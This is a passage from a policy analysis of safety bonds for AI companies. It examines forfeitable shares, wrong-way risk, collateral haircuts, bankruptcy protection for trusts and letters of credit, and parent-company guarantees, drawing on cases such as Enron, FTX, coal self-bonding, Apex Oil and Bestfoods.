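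The controlling share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to profits, so founders who forfeited it would lose power rather than money. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The charter therefore already has one condition that ends the founders' control, and it could add a serious breach of a safety commitment as another.

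Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also has votes without a financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and gives them the power to elect a majority of the board. Forfeiting shares would cost the trustees nothing, so a bond could influence them only through their concern for the company. Their lack of a financial stake could help them judge whether a breach had occurred, but they would be judging directors they had chosen. They also may not have the final say, since Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

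The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and has a large stake it could forfeit. Its 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion at the November valuation. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes its holdings at the end of 2025, when the company was worth much less, and reports that it made about $41 million in grants that year. If the Foundation forfeited a tenth of its stake, it would lose more than $30 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. Its directors would not lose any money of their own, so whether this would deter the Foundation depends on how much they care about that work compared with OpenAI's success.

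### Shareholders, votes and the board

Diluting all existing shareholders costs outside shareholders money for decisions they did not make. Coffee replies that a cash fine does the same and may also hurt workers. He adds that institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, own more than 70% of the shares in large American companies, are diversified enough to absorb the loss, and have the votes to replace managers. Institutions that own Anthropic shares could also absorb the loss, but they would not have the votes to replace its managers, because public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote.

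Investors can refuse to buy shares, and Coffee expected them to pay less for companies that seemed likely to break the law, so managers would feel the penalty before any offence. In 1981 he dismissed the worry that this would make it harder to raise capital, because few companies were then raising much of it by selling shares. AI companies now depend on share sales to pay for computing and on share awards to attract staff. This strengthens the pressure on managers, but it also makes a badly designed bond more harmful. The discount should be small for a company that investors trust. If investors face a 1% chance each year of losing 10% of their shares' value, their average loss is 0.1% a year.

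Coffee also relied on managers' fear of a takeover. A trustee with a large block of shares could sell it to a hostile buyer, who might replace the managers. This threat would not work at Anthropic, because new shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. At a company with ordinary voting rights, a 48% stake would give the public fund close to full control. To avoid this, the fund could receive non-voting shares that gain votes only when it sells them, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do. The fund should also sell steadily, since a government that kept a large stake would profit from the company's growth and might enforce the next commitment less strictly.

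Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to safety. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. A 10% stake would have fallen from about $201 billion to $158 billion. Either amount would be more than enough to deter a breach worth a few billion dollars, and any gain that comes from a higher company value tends to shrink as the share price falls. The stake could become too small to deter cheating if the share price collapsed but the gain from cheating did not. The shares might also be worth very little after a catastrophe that the company had caused.

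Directors who pledge a tenth of the company must reconcile the pledge with their duty to shareholders. Anthropic's board has more freedom to do this than most because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An ordinary company's directors could argue that the bond wins customers or satisfies a regulator. Once the shares are in escrow, the duty to shareholders becomes a reason to keep the commitment, because breaking it would expose shareholders to a loss of $150 billion. If the expected gain from breaking it were larger than the expected loss, the same duty would be a reason to break it.

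## Collateral that loses value when it is needed

A tenth of Anthropic is worth $150 billion only while investors expect the company to prosper. If one of its models caused a catastrophe, the shares in escrow would lose value with the rest, just as victims began to make claims. Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for collateral that loses value when the lender needs it.

### Specific and general wrong-way risk

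The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, distinguishes two forms of wrong-way risk in *Counterparty credit risk* (2026). The risk is specific when a bank's exposure to a particular client grows as that client becomes more likely to default, because of the nature of their dealings. It is general when clients become more likely to default as the whole market moves. The same distinction applies to collateral. An AI company's own shares carry specific wrong-way risk. A broad portfolio of other companies' shares carries general wrong-way risk, because a disaster large enough to ruin the AI company might also cause a stock market crash.

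A chip maker's shares fall between the two. The guidelines advise banks to consider treating the risk as specific, even without a legal connection, if the client depends heavily on the asset.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* bars banks from counting a borrower's own securities, because they "provide little protection as collateral". A bank that lent money to Anthropic therefore could not reduce its capital requirement by holding Anthropic shares as security.

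Collateral worth V today is worth rV after the event if it keeps a fraction r of its value. When r is 0.1, shares worth $150 billion become worth $15 billion. Past disasters suggest that r could be that low. Shares of Tepco, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, lost about 90% of their value in the three months after the 2011 accident. BP lost about half its value in the two months after its 2010 oil spill, but it had profitable oil fields elsewhere. An AI company that sells little besides its models might lose a larger share of its value than BP did if governments or customers stopped trusting those models.

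### A breach and a disaster

Suppose outside evaluators find that Anthropic has skipped the 90-day wait, and nobody has been harmed. The company still has its models, its cash and most of its customers. Even if the share price falls by 20%, a 10% stake is worth $120 billion. If waiting would have cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue for two years, it would gain $13.6 billion from the breach, and the stake is worth almost nine times that. Shares can therefore deter a breach that an inspector is likely to catch early.

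The $15 billion remaining after a disaster would cover 12% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, or 0.1% of the estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic.

The shares would also do little to deter the disaster itself. If Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $150 billion, its shareholders would lose $1.35 trillion before forfeiting anything. Forfeiting a tenth of what remained would increase their loss by about 1%. The shares would do just as little to deter a secret breach that comes to light only because it causes a disaster. When a regulator works out how many shares a company must stake, it should therefore base the chance of forfeiture only on the chance of catching a breach before it does serious harm.

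### Enron, bond insurers, FTX and coal

Enron, an American energy trader, used its own shares to insure itself. It had made large gains on investments in other companies, and it bought protection from entities called Raptors so that it would not have to report losses if those investments fell. William Powers, who led an investigation for Enron's board, told a U.S. House hearing in 2002 that the Raptors' main assets were Enron shares. When the investments and Enron's shares fell together in late 2000 and early 2001, two of the Raptors could not pay. To avoid a charge of more than $500 million, Enron gave the Raptors another $800 million of its shares. Enron's share price fell from about $90 in August 2000 to less than $1 by the end of November 2001.

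Banks made a similar mistake with mortgage securities, although they relied on other companies' promises. They bought guarantees from specialised bond insurers, most of which had top credit ratings and generally refused to post collateral. When American mortgages went bad, the banks' claims grew while the insurers became less able to pay them. *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), by the derivatives dealers' trade association ISDA, estimates that 12 banks took charges of about $54 billion between 2007 and 2010 because of the insurers' weakness. In 2009 UBS accepted about $2 billion to give up guarantees that should have been worth $6.6 billion. *Ambac clears deck of $1.4 billion CDO-squared* reports that Merrill Lynch accepted $500 million to cancel a set of guarantees it had already marked down to $1 billion.

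The cryptocurrency exchange FTX issued its own token, FTT. In November 2022 CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur* revealed that much of the balance sheet of FTX's sister company, the trading firm Alameda Research, consisted of this token. According to Unchained, Alameda's $14.6 billion of assets included $3.66 billion of FTT that it could sell and $2.16 billion of FTT collateral, together 40% of the total. FTX collapsed within days. Ossinger (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried gives most detailed explanation yet about FTX’s collapse*, reports that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, then told staff that "collateral" had shrunk from $60 billion to $9 billion. A jury later convicted him of fraud, so his figures are a rough guide at best. The technology writer Molly White, in *Annotated*, argues that FTX had been insolvent for some time and had propped up its accounts with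 tokens that it had created and could not easily sell.

Some American coal companies went further and posted only self-bonds, which were their own promises to pay for clean-up. Then demand for coal fell, and Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while Insurance Journal (2016) gives $3.6 billion, based on the companies' securities filings. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one operator to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the operator went bankrupt first. The state let it keep mining in the hope that the revenue would help pay for the clean-up, and settled for a $61 million claim that would rank ahead of other creditors' claims if the company was liquidated.

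| Asset | Earlier or promised value | Later value | Share kept (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron shares, 2000–01 | About $90 each | Under $1 each | About 1% or less |
| FTX's "collateral", 2022 | $60 billion | $9 billion | 15% |
| Wyoming's coal self-bond, 2015 | $411 million | $61 million priority claim | 15% |
| UBS's mortgage guarantees, 2009 | $6.6 billion | About $2 billion | 30% |

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they show how low r can go rather than its usual value. The coal case also ended better than it looks in the table. Wyoming's operator replaced its self-bond about 17 months after the order, and by late 2017 the other bankrupt companies had replaced theirs or were expected to. Taxpayers were lucky that the companies survived bankruptcy, since the state had almost no security in the meantime.

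### How AI companies depend on one another

An AI developer could try to avoid the problem by pledging assets other than its own shares, such as chips, cloud credits or shares in its suppliers. But the value of many of these assets depends on the same demand for AI.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chip maker TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. All seven sell chips, chip components or computing to the AI industry. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose on both its shares and the computing bill of at least $121.3 billion that Anthropic owes it. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, worth about $340 billion, would fall to about $34 billion if OpenAI lost 90% of its value.

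Chips also serve as security for loans. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in 2023 and arranged to borrow another $7.5 billion in 2024. If governments restricted AI training after a disaster, lenders might seize chips from several borrowers at once and find few buyers. A regulator that held chips as a safety bond would have to sell in the same market. Chips lose value even without a disaster, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply.

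Anthropic has fewer chips to offer as collateral than OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic relies more on rented computing, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers directly. As collateral, a data-centre lease or a cloud credit is worth only what someone else would pay to take it over, and the contract may not allow a transfer. After a disaster, a long, expensive lease could be a liability that nobody would take over.

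Suppose a regulator accepts a $50 billion bond made up of five equal parts: the developer's own shares, chips, cloud credits, shares in chip makers, and short-term government securities. If, after a disaster, the developer's shares keep 10% of their value, the chips and cloud credits 30%, the chip makers' shares 50%, and the government securities 100%, only $22 billion remains. These percentages are guesses, but they show how a bond that looks diversified can lose more than half its value.

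No AI catastrophe has happened, so the effect can't be measured directly, but markets have reacted sharply to smaller surprises. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, as investors worried that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to build capable models. Broadcom fell by about the same percentage, and some electricity companies that hoped to supply data centres fell further. But Microsoft lost only about 2%, and Meta rose.

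Whether the assets lose value together therefore depends on the event. If customers blamed Anthropic alone for a disaster, they might switch to Google or OpenAI, and chips might keep their value because those companies would need more of them. If governments stopped all frontier training, almost every asset in the industry would lose value. A regulator cannot know in advance which will happen, and the worst disasters seem the most likely to lead to a general halt.

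### Haircuts

A lender can allow for falling prices by deducting a percentage, called a haircut, from the value of collateral. The Basel Committee's standard haircuts are zero for cash, 0.5% for top-rated government debt due within a year, 4% for such debt due in more than five years, 20% for shares in a main stock index and 30% for other listed shares. The committee assumes that the lender revalues the collateral daily and can sell it within ten business days.

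A safety regulator would need much larger haircuts because it might spend a year in court before it could sell the collateral. The Basel rules increase haircuts with the square root of the time involved. A year has about 250 business days, 25 times the standard period, so the haircuts would be five times as large. The haircut would be 2.5% for short-term government debt and 100% for index shares, which would make the shares worthless as collateral. This applies the formula well beyond the days or weeks it is meant for, but it shows why a bond that takes a long time to collect should not consist of shares.

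The standard haircuts also reflect ordinary market movements. To cover a disaster that leaves a developer's shares with a tenth of their value, the haircut would have to be 90%. Anthropic would then have to stake $500 billion of shares, a third of the company, for the bond to be worth $50 billion afterwards. At that size, shares would no longer be cheaper than cash as a way to deter a breach. A 1% yearly chance that a regulator wrongly takes the stake would cost shareholders an expected $5 billion a year, compared with $4.5 billion for a $50 billion cash bond under the earlier assumptions.

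### Government securities and other outside assets

Short-term government securities are the simplest remedy. Their value does not depend on the AI industry, and investors often buy them in a crisis. Longer-term government debt is less suitable because it loses value when interest rates rise. A $50 billion bond in short-term securities would still cost $4.5 billion a year.

A broad portfolio of shares outside the AI industry would earn more, but it carries general wrong-way risk. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about a third in five weeks at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. To have $50 billion left after a similar fall, a company would need to post about $75 billion. If the portfolio returned 8% a year and the company could have earned 12%, posting it would cost $3 billion a year, plus $0.75 billion for wrongful forfeitures. The total is lower than for government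 securities only because the company also bears the risk of portfolio losses. An ordinary index fund would be a poor choice, since a few large technology companies make up much of the American market.

Outside investors could put up the money instead. It would sit in safe assets, so it would not lose value when the developer's shares fell. AI Frontiers estimates that developers would have to pay these investors 10% to 14% a year, or $5 billion to $7 billion a year for $50 billion of cover. But AI Frontiers expects the market to supply only $350 million to $500 million at first, at most 1% of the $50 billion needed.

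A third party's promise to pay is weaker security than its cash, because the third party may fail before it pays. GAO reports that a surety company failed after backing $760,000 of coal bonds in Alabama, and that the state had collected only $127,000 by May 2017. A regulator that accepts a promise therefore has to check that the third party would also survive the disaster.

### Calls for more collateral

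A regulator could also require the company to add collateral whenever the collateral's value falls below a set level. Banks do this daily with many trading clients, and it works well when prices fall gradually and the client has cash to spare. In a crisis, demanding more collateral can speed up the client's failure. The Basel Committee notes that the investment firm Archegos defaulted in 2021 when it could not meet a huge demand after sharp falls in a few technology stocks.

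Enron had made several promises of this kind. According to *Understanding Whitewing*, Enron might have to deliver more shares to one of its vehicles if the price fell below $28. At $7, it would have needed four times as many shares as at $28 to provide the same value. Separately, Enron lost its investment-grade credit rating on November 28, 2001, which made $3.3 billion of liabilities fall due. An analyst quoted in *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (de Rouffignac, 2001) expected the company to file for bankruptcy, and it did so four days after the downgrade.

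The bond insurers had the same problem. Some had agreed to post collateral only if they were downgraded several times, and by then they could not afford it. ISDA argues that they should have posted it from the first day. Coal regulators sometimes did not require a struggling operator to buy a new bond, because they feared that doing so would make the operator less likely to restore the land.

Suppose Anthropic stakes 10% of its shares and promises that they will always be worth at least $50 billion. If the company's value falls to $150 billion, the stake is worth $15 billion and the regulator can demand another $35 billion. Anthropic might have to raise this cash while losing customers and still having to pay suppliers. If it issued more shares to the fund instead, the fund would have to hold a third of the company, and investors who expected this dilution would have another reason to sell.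 If the company's value fell below $50 billion, even all of its shares would not cover the promised amount.

A company that intends to keep a promise to add collateral has to hold the cash in reserve before the regulator demands it. At the 8% annual rate used earlier, holding $35 billion costs $2.8 billion a year. The regulator could instead collect the money while the share price is high. Anthropic could sell $10 billion of new shares a year, less than 1% of the company at the offer price, and put the proceeds into government securities until the bond reached $50 billion.

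The company could post these securities against harm and separately stake 10% of its shares against a breach. Once complete, the two bonds would cost about $6 billion a year, or 7% of Anthropic's revenue at the October rate. If a breach led to a disaster, the regulator would still have $50 billion for victims, regardless of what the shares were worth.

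## Keeping the collateral out of the company's bankruptcy

Even if the $50 billion in government securities keeps its value, the company that posted it might go bankrupt, and its lenders and suppliers would then want the money too. Who legally owns the securities determines whether victims get all of the money and how soon.

### How bankruptcy treats a company's property

An American company that can't pay its debts can file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code and keep operating while it negotiates a repayment plan. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets. Either way, the filing creates an "estate" out of everything in which the company has a legal or financial interest. Law Journal Newsletters' *Draw on Letter of Credit Has Same Effect As Cash Forfeiture* (2004) notes that this includes a right to have money returned later. A company that will get its bond back if it keeps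 its promise has such a right.

The filing also triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting debts or seizing estate property without the bankruptcy court's permission. Governments are partly exempt. In a 1986 case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that they can continue lawsuits to stop violations of safety laws or to establish the damages owed, but the exemption lets them enforce only nonmonetary judgments. A public agency could therefore go on deciding whether an AI company had broken its commitment, but might not be able to take a bond that still belonged to the company. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that the tax authorities had to return equipment they had seized from a swimming-pool company the day before it filed for bankruptcy.

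Lenders with collateral get paid first, up to the value of that collateral. The costs of running the company during bankruptcy come next, followed by a few favoured debts, such as some wages and taxes. Ordinary suppliers and people injured before the filing share what is left. According to the law professor Michael Ohlrogge's *Down the Tubes* (2023), most penalties for pollution before the filing also rank this low, while penalties for pollution after it rank higher.

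A forfeited bond could rank even lower. In Chapter 7, penalties that don't compensate anyone for an actual loss come after ordinary creditors' claims, and the trustee can cancel a lien that secures such a penalty. If an AI company forfeits a bond for skipping a test and nobody was hurt, the forfeiture looks much like one of these penalties. Pledged collateral is therefore less reliable for a bond that penalizes a breach than for one that compensates victims.

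The estate can also claw back some earlier transfers. One kind is a preference, a payment or pledge for an existing debt that an insolvent company makes within 90 days before filing and that favours one creditor over others. Another is a fraudulent transfer, which can be an honest deal in which an insolvent company gave up property for too little. Federal law reaches back two years for fraudulent transfers, and many state laws reach back four.

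Neither rule poses much risk to a company that posts its bond while it is healthy. But if Anthropic had to add $35 billion after its share price collapsed, as in the earlier example, and filed for bankruptcy within 90 days, other creditors could try to recover the money. If it had instead added $2.5 billion each quarter, usually only the last instalment would be at risk.

### Six ways to hold a bond

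| Form | Who bears the loss | What could undo it | Speed of payment after a filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit with the state | The company | The stay, or a late deposit | Months, if the state needs court permission |
| Irrevocable trust | The company | Late funding, or too much control by the company | Days or weeks after a finding of breach |
| Special-purpose company | The company | A court treating the transfer as a loan, or a bankruptcy filing of its own | Weeks, or more than a year if someone challenges it |
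| Standby letter of credit | The bank, then the company's estate | Expiry, fraud or the bank's failure | About a week |
| Surety bond | The surety, then the company's estate | The surety's failure or legal defences | Months |
| Pledge of securities | The company | The stay, or cancellation of the lien | Months or years |

The company still owns an interest in property it deposits or pledges, so the regulator is a secured creditor and has to wait to collect. If the collateral is cash, the court may even let the company spend it, provided the regulator gets "adequate protection", such as a claim on other assets. Baird and Picker (2002) warn in *Enron*, a set of law school teaching materials, that secured creditors may receive no interest and may get paid years later on different terms.

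A company that puts securities in an irrevocable trust gives up ownership of them. The trustee holds them for the people named in the trust deed, and if the company goes bankrupt, its estate gets only the company's right to whatever remains when the trust ends. The company must not be able to withdraw the securities or replace the trustee at will.

Such a trust usually cannot file for bankruptcy itself. Judge Allan Gropper (2009), in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc*, explains that a trust can file only if it exists to carry on a business. An appeals court had ruled that a trust set up to secure loans to Eastern Air Lines did not qualify. Gropper let a trust that owned a shopping mall file because it was run for profit. A trust that only holds government securities for victims is more like the Eastern trust than the mall trust.

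A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the regulator presents certain documents, regardless of any dispute between the regulator and the company. American courts "overwhelmingly" hold that the money belongs to the bank, according to Business Law Today, so the bankruptcy stay does not prevent payment. A Florida court ruled otherwise in Twist Cap in 1979, but the legal handbook chapter *9.6 Letters of Credit in Bankruptcy* reports that later courts largely rejected or ignored that ruling. In a case summarised by the International Chamber of Commerce, a landlord collected the full amount of a letter of credit after its tenant became insolvent. The tenant's trustee sued to recover the money and lost.

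A letter of credit does not solve every problem. According to Mondaq's *Exploring the Boundaries of the Independence Principle*, once the bank has paid, the underlying contract determines who gets the cash. A regulator that collected $50 billion but was owed $10 billion might have to return the other $40 billion. The recipient may also lose the money if the company obtained the letter shortly before bankruptcy. In 1982 the oil company Compton obtained one for an unpaid supplier the day before creditors forced Compton into bankruptcy. An appeals court let the trustee recover the letter's value from the supplier, because the bank held Compton's assets as security.

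Few banks could issue a letter this large. US national banks can generally expose no more than 15% of their capital to one customer without top-quality collateral. For JPMorgan, which has about $345 billion of equity, the limit would be around $50 billion. Several banks could share the risk. The company could also give the bank government securities as collateral, but it would then tie up as much money as it would in a trust and pay the bank a fee as well.

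A surety also pays with its own money, but it can first investigate the claim and raise defences. It often asks the company for collateral to secure repayment. If that collateral is a letter of credit, the letter and its proceeds generally stay outside the bankruptcy estate, according to *Letters of Credit in Bankruptcy*. The surety can then pass the loss to the bank that issued the letter, which is left with a claim on the bankrupt company.

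### LTV Steel and General Growth

The remaining form is a special-purpose company, which buys assets from the main company and does little except hold them. Catastrophe bonds usually keep investors' money in one. If the sale is genuine, the assets no longer belong to the seller and should stay out of its bankruptcy. Lawyers call such a company bankruptcy-remote, and two famous cases show how well this separation holds in practice.

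LTV Steel used two of these companies to borrow against its unpaid customer invoices and its stock of steel. In 1994 it agreed to sell its invoices to a subsidiary, which borrowed $270 million against them from Abbey National, a British bank. LTV filed for bankruptcy in December 2000, but the subsidiaries did not. On the first day, LTV asked the court to let it use the cash from the invoices and steel anyway, arguing that the sales had really been loans. It said it would otherwise have to close.

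The court agreed. Abbey National objected, but Judge William Bodoh refused to change the order. He said he could not decide whether the sales were genuine without a full hearing, and that LTV had at least some interest in goods it had made with its own labour. Closing LTV would have put thousands of people out of work and cost 100,000 retirees their medical benefits. The lenders received interest payments and a claim on LTV's newer invoices and inventory. The case settled before any final ruling on the sales, so the court never struck down the structure, but the lenders lost control of the cash when they most wanted it.

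General Growth Properties, which owned or managed over 200 American shopping centres, put many of its properties into separate companies. Some of these could file for bankruptcy only if two independent managers agreed. In April 2009 General Growth and hundreds of its subsidiaries filed, including solvent ones whose loans were not yet due. General Growth had already replaced independent managers supplied by an outside firm, who learned of their dismissal only after the filing.

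The lenders asked Gropper to dismiss some of the cases. He refused because the managers of a solvent company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and because these managers could consider the needs of the whole group. He wrote that lenders who had expected an independent manager to veto a filing "were mistaken". But he did not merge the companies' assets and debts, and he held that the lenders kept their rights to their collateral. The lenders still faced delay, and the insurer MetLife complained that it was getting no interest on a loan secured only by shares in a subsidiary.

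A special-purpose company holding a safety bond would be safer than either of these if it had no debts to refinance and the developer had never used its assets to pay daily bills. But if the company were a subsidiary, its managers would still answer to the developer. An independent trust avoids that conflict, and there is little reason to use a company to hold government securities.

### Safety duties that survive bankruptcy

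Some duties continue even when a company cannot pay its debts. Quanta Resources, which processed waste oil, went bankrupt in 1981 with about 470,000 gallons of toxic oil at sites in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee abandoned both sites because they were worth less than nothing to creditors. At the New York site, he also removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million on decontamination.

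In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee cannot abandon property in violation of laws reasonably designed to protect the public from "identified hazards". A similar rule could stop the trustee of an AI company from dismissing the people who guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. But the court called this limit on trustees narrow and said it does not cover speculative future violations. A state would have a stronger case if it had already passed a law requiring specific security measures for dangerous models.

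In *United States v. Apex Oil Company, Incorporated* (2009), Apex argued that its earlier bankruptcy had discharged, or cancelled, its duty to carry out a clean-up that it said would cost $150 million. Judge Richard Posner disagreed. Bankruptcy cancels claims that give someone a right to payment, and the federal waste law allowed the government to demand a clean-up but not money. The duty survived even though Apex would have to hire someone to do the work. By contrast, a polluter in an earlier Supreme Court case escaped a clean-up order because the state was by then seeking money from him.

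An order to secure a model or stop deploying it would therefore be more likely to survive an AI company's bankruptcy than an order to pay a fine or add $10 billion to a bond. Apex argued, however, that a company still facing the bill for complying with such an order would have to liquidate, leaving nobody to do the work. Posner accepted that this could happen in some cases, but noted that the government thought it was better off overall if such orders survived. A liquidated AI developer would also have to sell or delete its models, and the highest bidder might not be the safest owner.

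The rule also has gaps. *Bankruptcy as Bailout* describes how coal companies used bankruptcy to escape federal obligations and argues that many of their methods were illegal.

### How companies responded to the Apex ruling

Ohlrogge used the Apex ruling as a natural experiment. The ruling bound courts only in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so he looked at companies that operated only there and would probably file for bankruptcy there. NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy* reports that these companies cut toxic releases at their sites by 12% to 30% after the ruling, by choosing cleaner ways to dispose of waste. Many of their lenders added stricter terms about toxic waste to their loans. The ruling gave lenders a reason to do this, since clean-up costs would now come out of money that might have repaid them.

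Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, found similar effects across the country. They studied 5,575 facilities belonging to 563 listed companies between 2004 and 2012. After the ruling, heavy polluters close to bankruptcy paid more to borrow, cut their emissions and did more to prevent pollution. They found no change for chemicals that the waste law did not cover, which suggests that the ruling was the cause. If companies outside the Seventh Circuit also responded, comparing them with companies inside it would understate the effect.

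The economist Laura Starks questioned the size of Chen and colleagues' result, a roughly 19% cut in toxic releases. The ruling came during the financial crisis and shortly before a new administration tightened enforcement, which could have affected heavy polluters most. The comparison with other chemicals only partly answers this objection, because enforcement may also have focused on the chemicals that the waste law covered.

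In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge followed about 350 companies that went bankrupt and matched each of their facilities with five similar ones owned by companies that did not. Violations of water-pollution permits rose by about 50% as bankruptcy approached, then quickly fell back to their earlier level after the companies filed. The rise was largest at companies that were short of cash or had little capital. An AI developer may likewise be most tempted to cut safety work in the years before it files for bankruptcy.

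An AI company's suppliers could act as lenders did in these studies. Anthropic's suppliers Google and Amazon, which would rank behind victims for the money in a trust, might ask how Anthropic manages its risks. They might instead ask for collateral of their own, which would leave victims less to collect beyond the money in the trust.

### Choosing a form for an AI company's assets

Cash and government securities belong in an irrevocable trust. A smaller letter of credit could provide money in the first week, while the trustee waits for a finding of breach or harm.

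A trust can also hold a developer's own shares, but that does not protect their value. Shareholders are paid last in bankruptcy, and a reorganisation plan often cancels the old shares. The regulator should therefore be able to claim and sell the shares before the developer files for bankruptcy. A trust works as well for shares in other companies as it does for cash.

Model weights make poor collateral. A regulator could hold a copy, but the developer would still have its own, and selling a dangerous model to pay victims could harm more people. A special-purpose company could own the weights and license them to the developer, but as with LTV's invoices, a court would probably be reluctant to cut the developer off from an asset its whole business needs.

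Compute contracts are even harder to use as collateral. In bankruptcy, a company can generally choose which unfinished contracts to keep and which to drop, and a clause that ends a contract because of the bankruptcy is usually unenforceable. If the company drops a contract it had pledged to a regulator, the regulator might have nothing to sell.

A bankrupt developer might have to keep operating for safety reasons, for instance to guard its weights, watch for misuse and warn customers about faults. It could then make a stronger version of LTV's argument by saying that dangerous models would be left unguarded without the bond money. A court might agree if the bond was a deposit or a pledge, and money meant for victims would then pay the company's running costs. Bankrupt companies can often borrow instead by giving the new lender priority, and Ohlrogge found that some had cited environmental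 compliance as a reason to borrow this way. But lenders might refuse after an AI catastrophe.

The regulator could avoid this conflict by requiring a separate trust for safe operation and shutdown, much as landfill owners set money aside for closure. If guarding the weights and monitoring users cost $500 million a year, a $1 billion trust would cover two years. If the company stopped paying the guards, the trustee could pay them directly, leaving the $50 billion available to victims.

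### What victims would collect

Suppose a disaster leaves an AI company with $100 billion, including $50 billion that it could have posted as a bond. The company owes $20 billion to secured lenders, $400 billion to suppliers and $1.6 trillion to victims.

| What happened to the $50 billion | Victims receive | Share of their losses |
|---|---|---|
| The company spent it before the disaster | $24 billion | 1.5% |
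| The company kept it, but posted no bond | $64 billion | 4.0% |
| The company put it in a trust for victims | About $74 billion | 4.6% |

The trust gives victims about $50 billion more than they would get from a company that had spent the money. If the company would have kept the money, victims gain only about $10 billion, all of it at the suppliers' expense. The trust protects the $50 billion without increasing it, so more than 95% of the harm is still uncompensated.

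## Guarantees from parent companies and strategic investors

Victims could collect more than an AI company owns if someone richer had promised to pay the rest. The obvious candidates are the company's parent, if it has one, and the technology companies that have invested in it. If the company has reachable assets of A and a guarantor promises up to Q, victims who suffer harm of H can collect

min(A + Q, H)

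A guarantee therefore helps victims whenever the guarantor can pay. Its effect on safety depends on who makes the decisions. A parent that owns the whole company controls it and would lose both A and Q. A guarantor with a minority stake would lose Q, while the people running the developer would still have only A at risk.

### Guarantees and their neighbours

Lawyers distinguish a parent company's guarantee from several other ways in which a parent can end up paying.

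| Arrangement | When the parent pays | Who can demand payment |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The subsidiary owes money and fails to pay | Whoever holds the guarantee, such as a regulator |
| Piercing the corporate veil | A court finds that the parent abused the subsidiary's separate status, for example to commit fraud | Victims, after a lawsuit |
| Direct liability | The parent itself caused the harm | Victims or the government |
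| Keep-well letter | The subsidiary runs short of money | Usually only the subsidiary |
| Indemnity | The person whom the parent promised to protect suffers a loss | That person |

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company is directly liable as the "operator" of a subsidiary's polluting plant only if the parent ran the plant itself. The federal Superfund law makes the owner or operator of a toxic site pay for the clean-up. CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a chemical maker whose plant in Michigan polluted the ground. Parents normally appoint directors, approve budgets and set general policies, and the Court held that such control over a subsidiary does not make the parent an operator. It sent the case back so that lower courts could examine the part played by a CPC environmental manager who had no job at the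 subsidiary.

### How Bestfoods changed pollution

Before *Bestfoods*, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was an operator. Some held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others required victims to pierce the corporate veil. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses this difference to measure the ruling's effect.

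The study compared American plants from 1994 to 2003, using the government's records of toxic releases. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main comparison was between plants in the affected regions and other plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals. After the ruling, the newly protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. The increase was about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents.

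The plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes to prevent pollution, and they did not produce more goods or employ more people. The increase in pollution was concentrated at subsidiaries with weak finances, where a parent's protection from liability matters most. Akey and Appel also found that more subsidiaries had poor credit scores afterwards, possibly because parents left less money in them.

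The ruling affected regions rather than individual plants, and the study covers only eleven regions, so an unrelated regional change could have distorted the result. This is less likely because pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, and the result held when Akey and Appel left out each region in turn.

A guarantee would give the parent more to lose, reversing the change that *Bestfoods* made. Its effect might be larger than that of *Bestfoods*, because a signed promise is more certain than a lawsuit under a disputed legal test. But an AI developer may not know which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, whereas a factory manager knows which equipment reduces waste.

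### Johnson & Johnson's $61.5 billion promise

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) made one of the largest promises of this kind in October 2021. More than 38,000 people with ovarian cancer and over 400 with mesothelioma were suing J&J and the subsidiary that sold its baby powder. They alleged that the powder's talc contained asbestos, which J&J denied. In one Missouri case, 20 plaintiffs won $2.24 billion. The subsidiary had already paid about $3.5 billion in verdicts and settlements and nearly $1 billion in legal costs.

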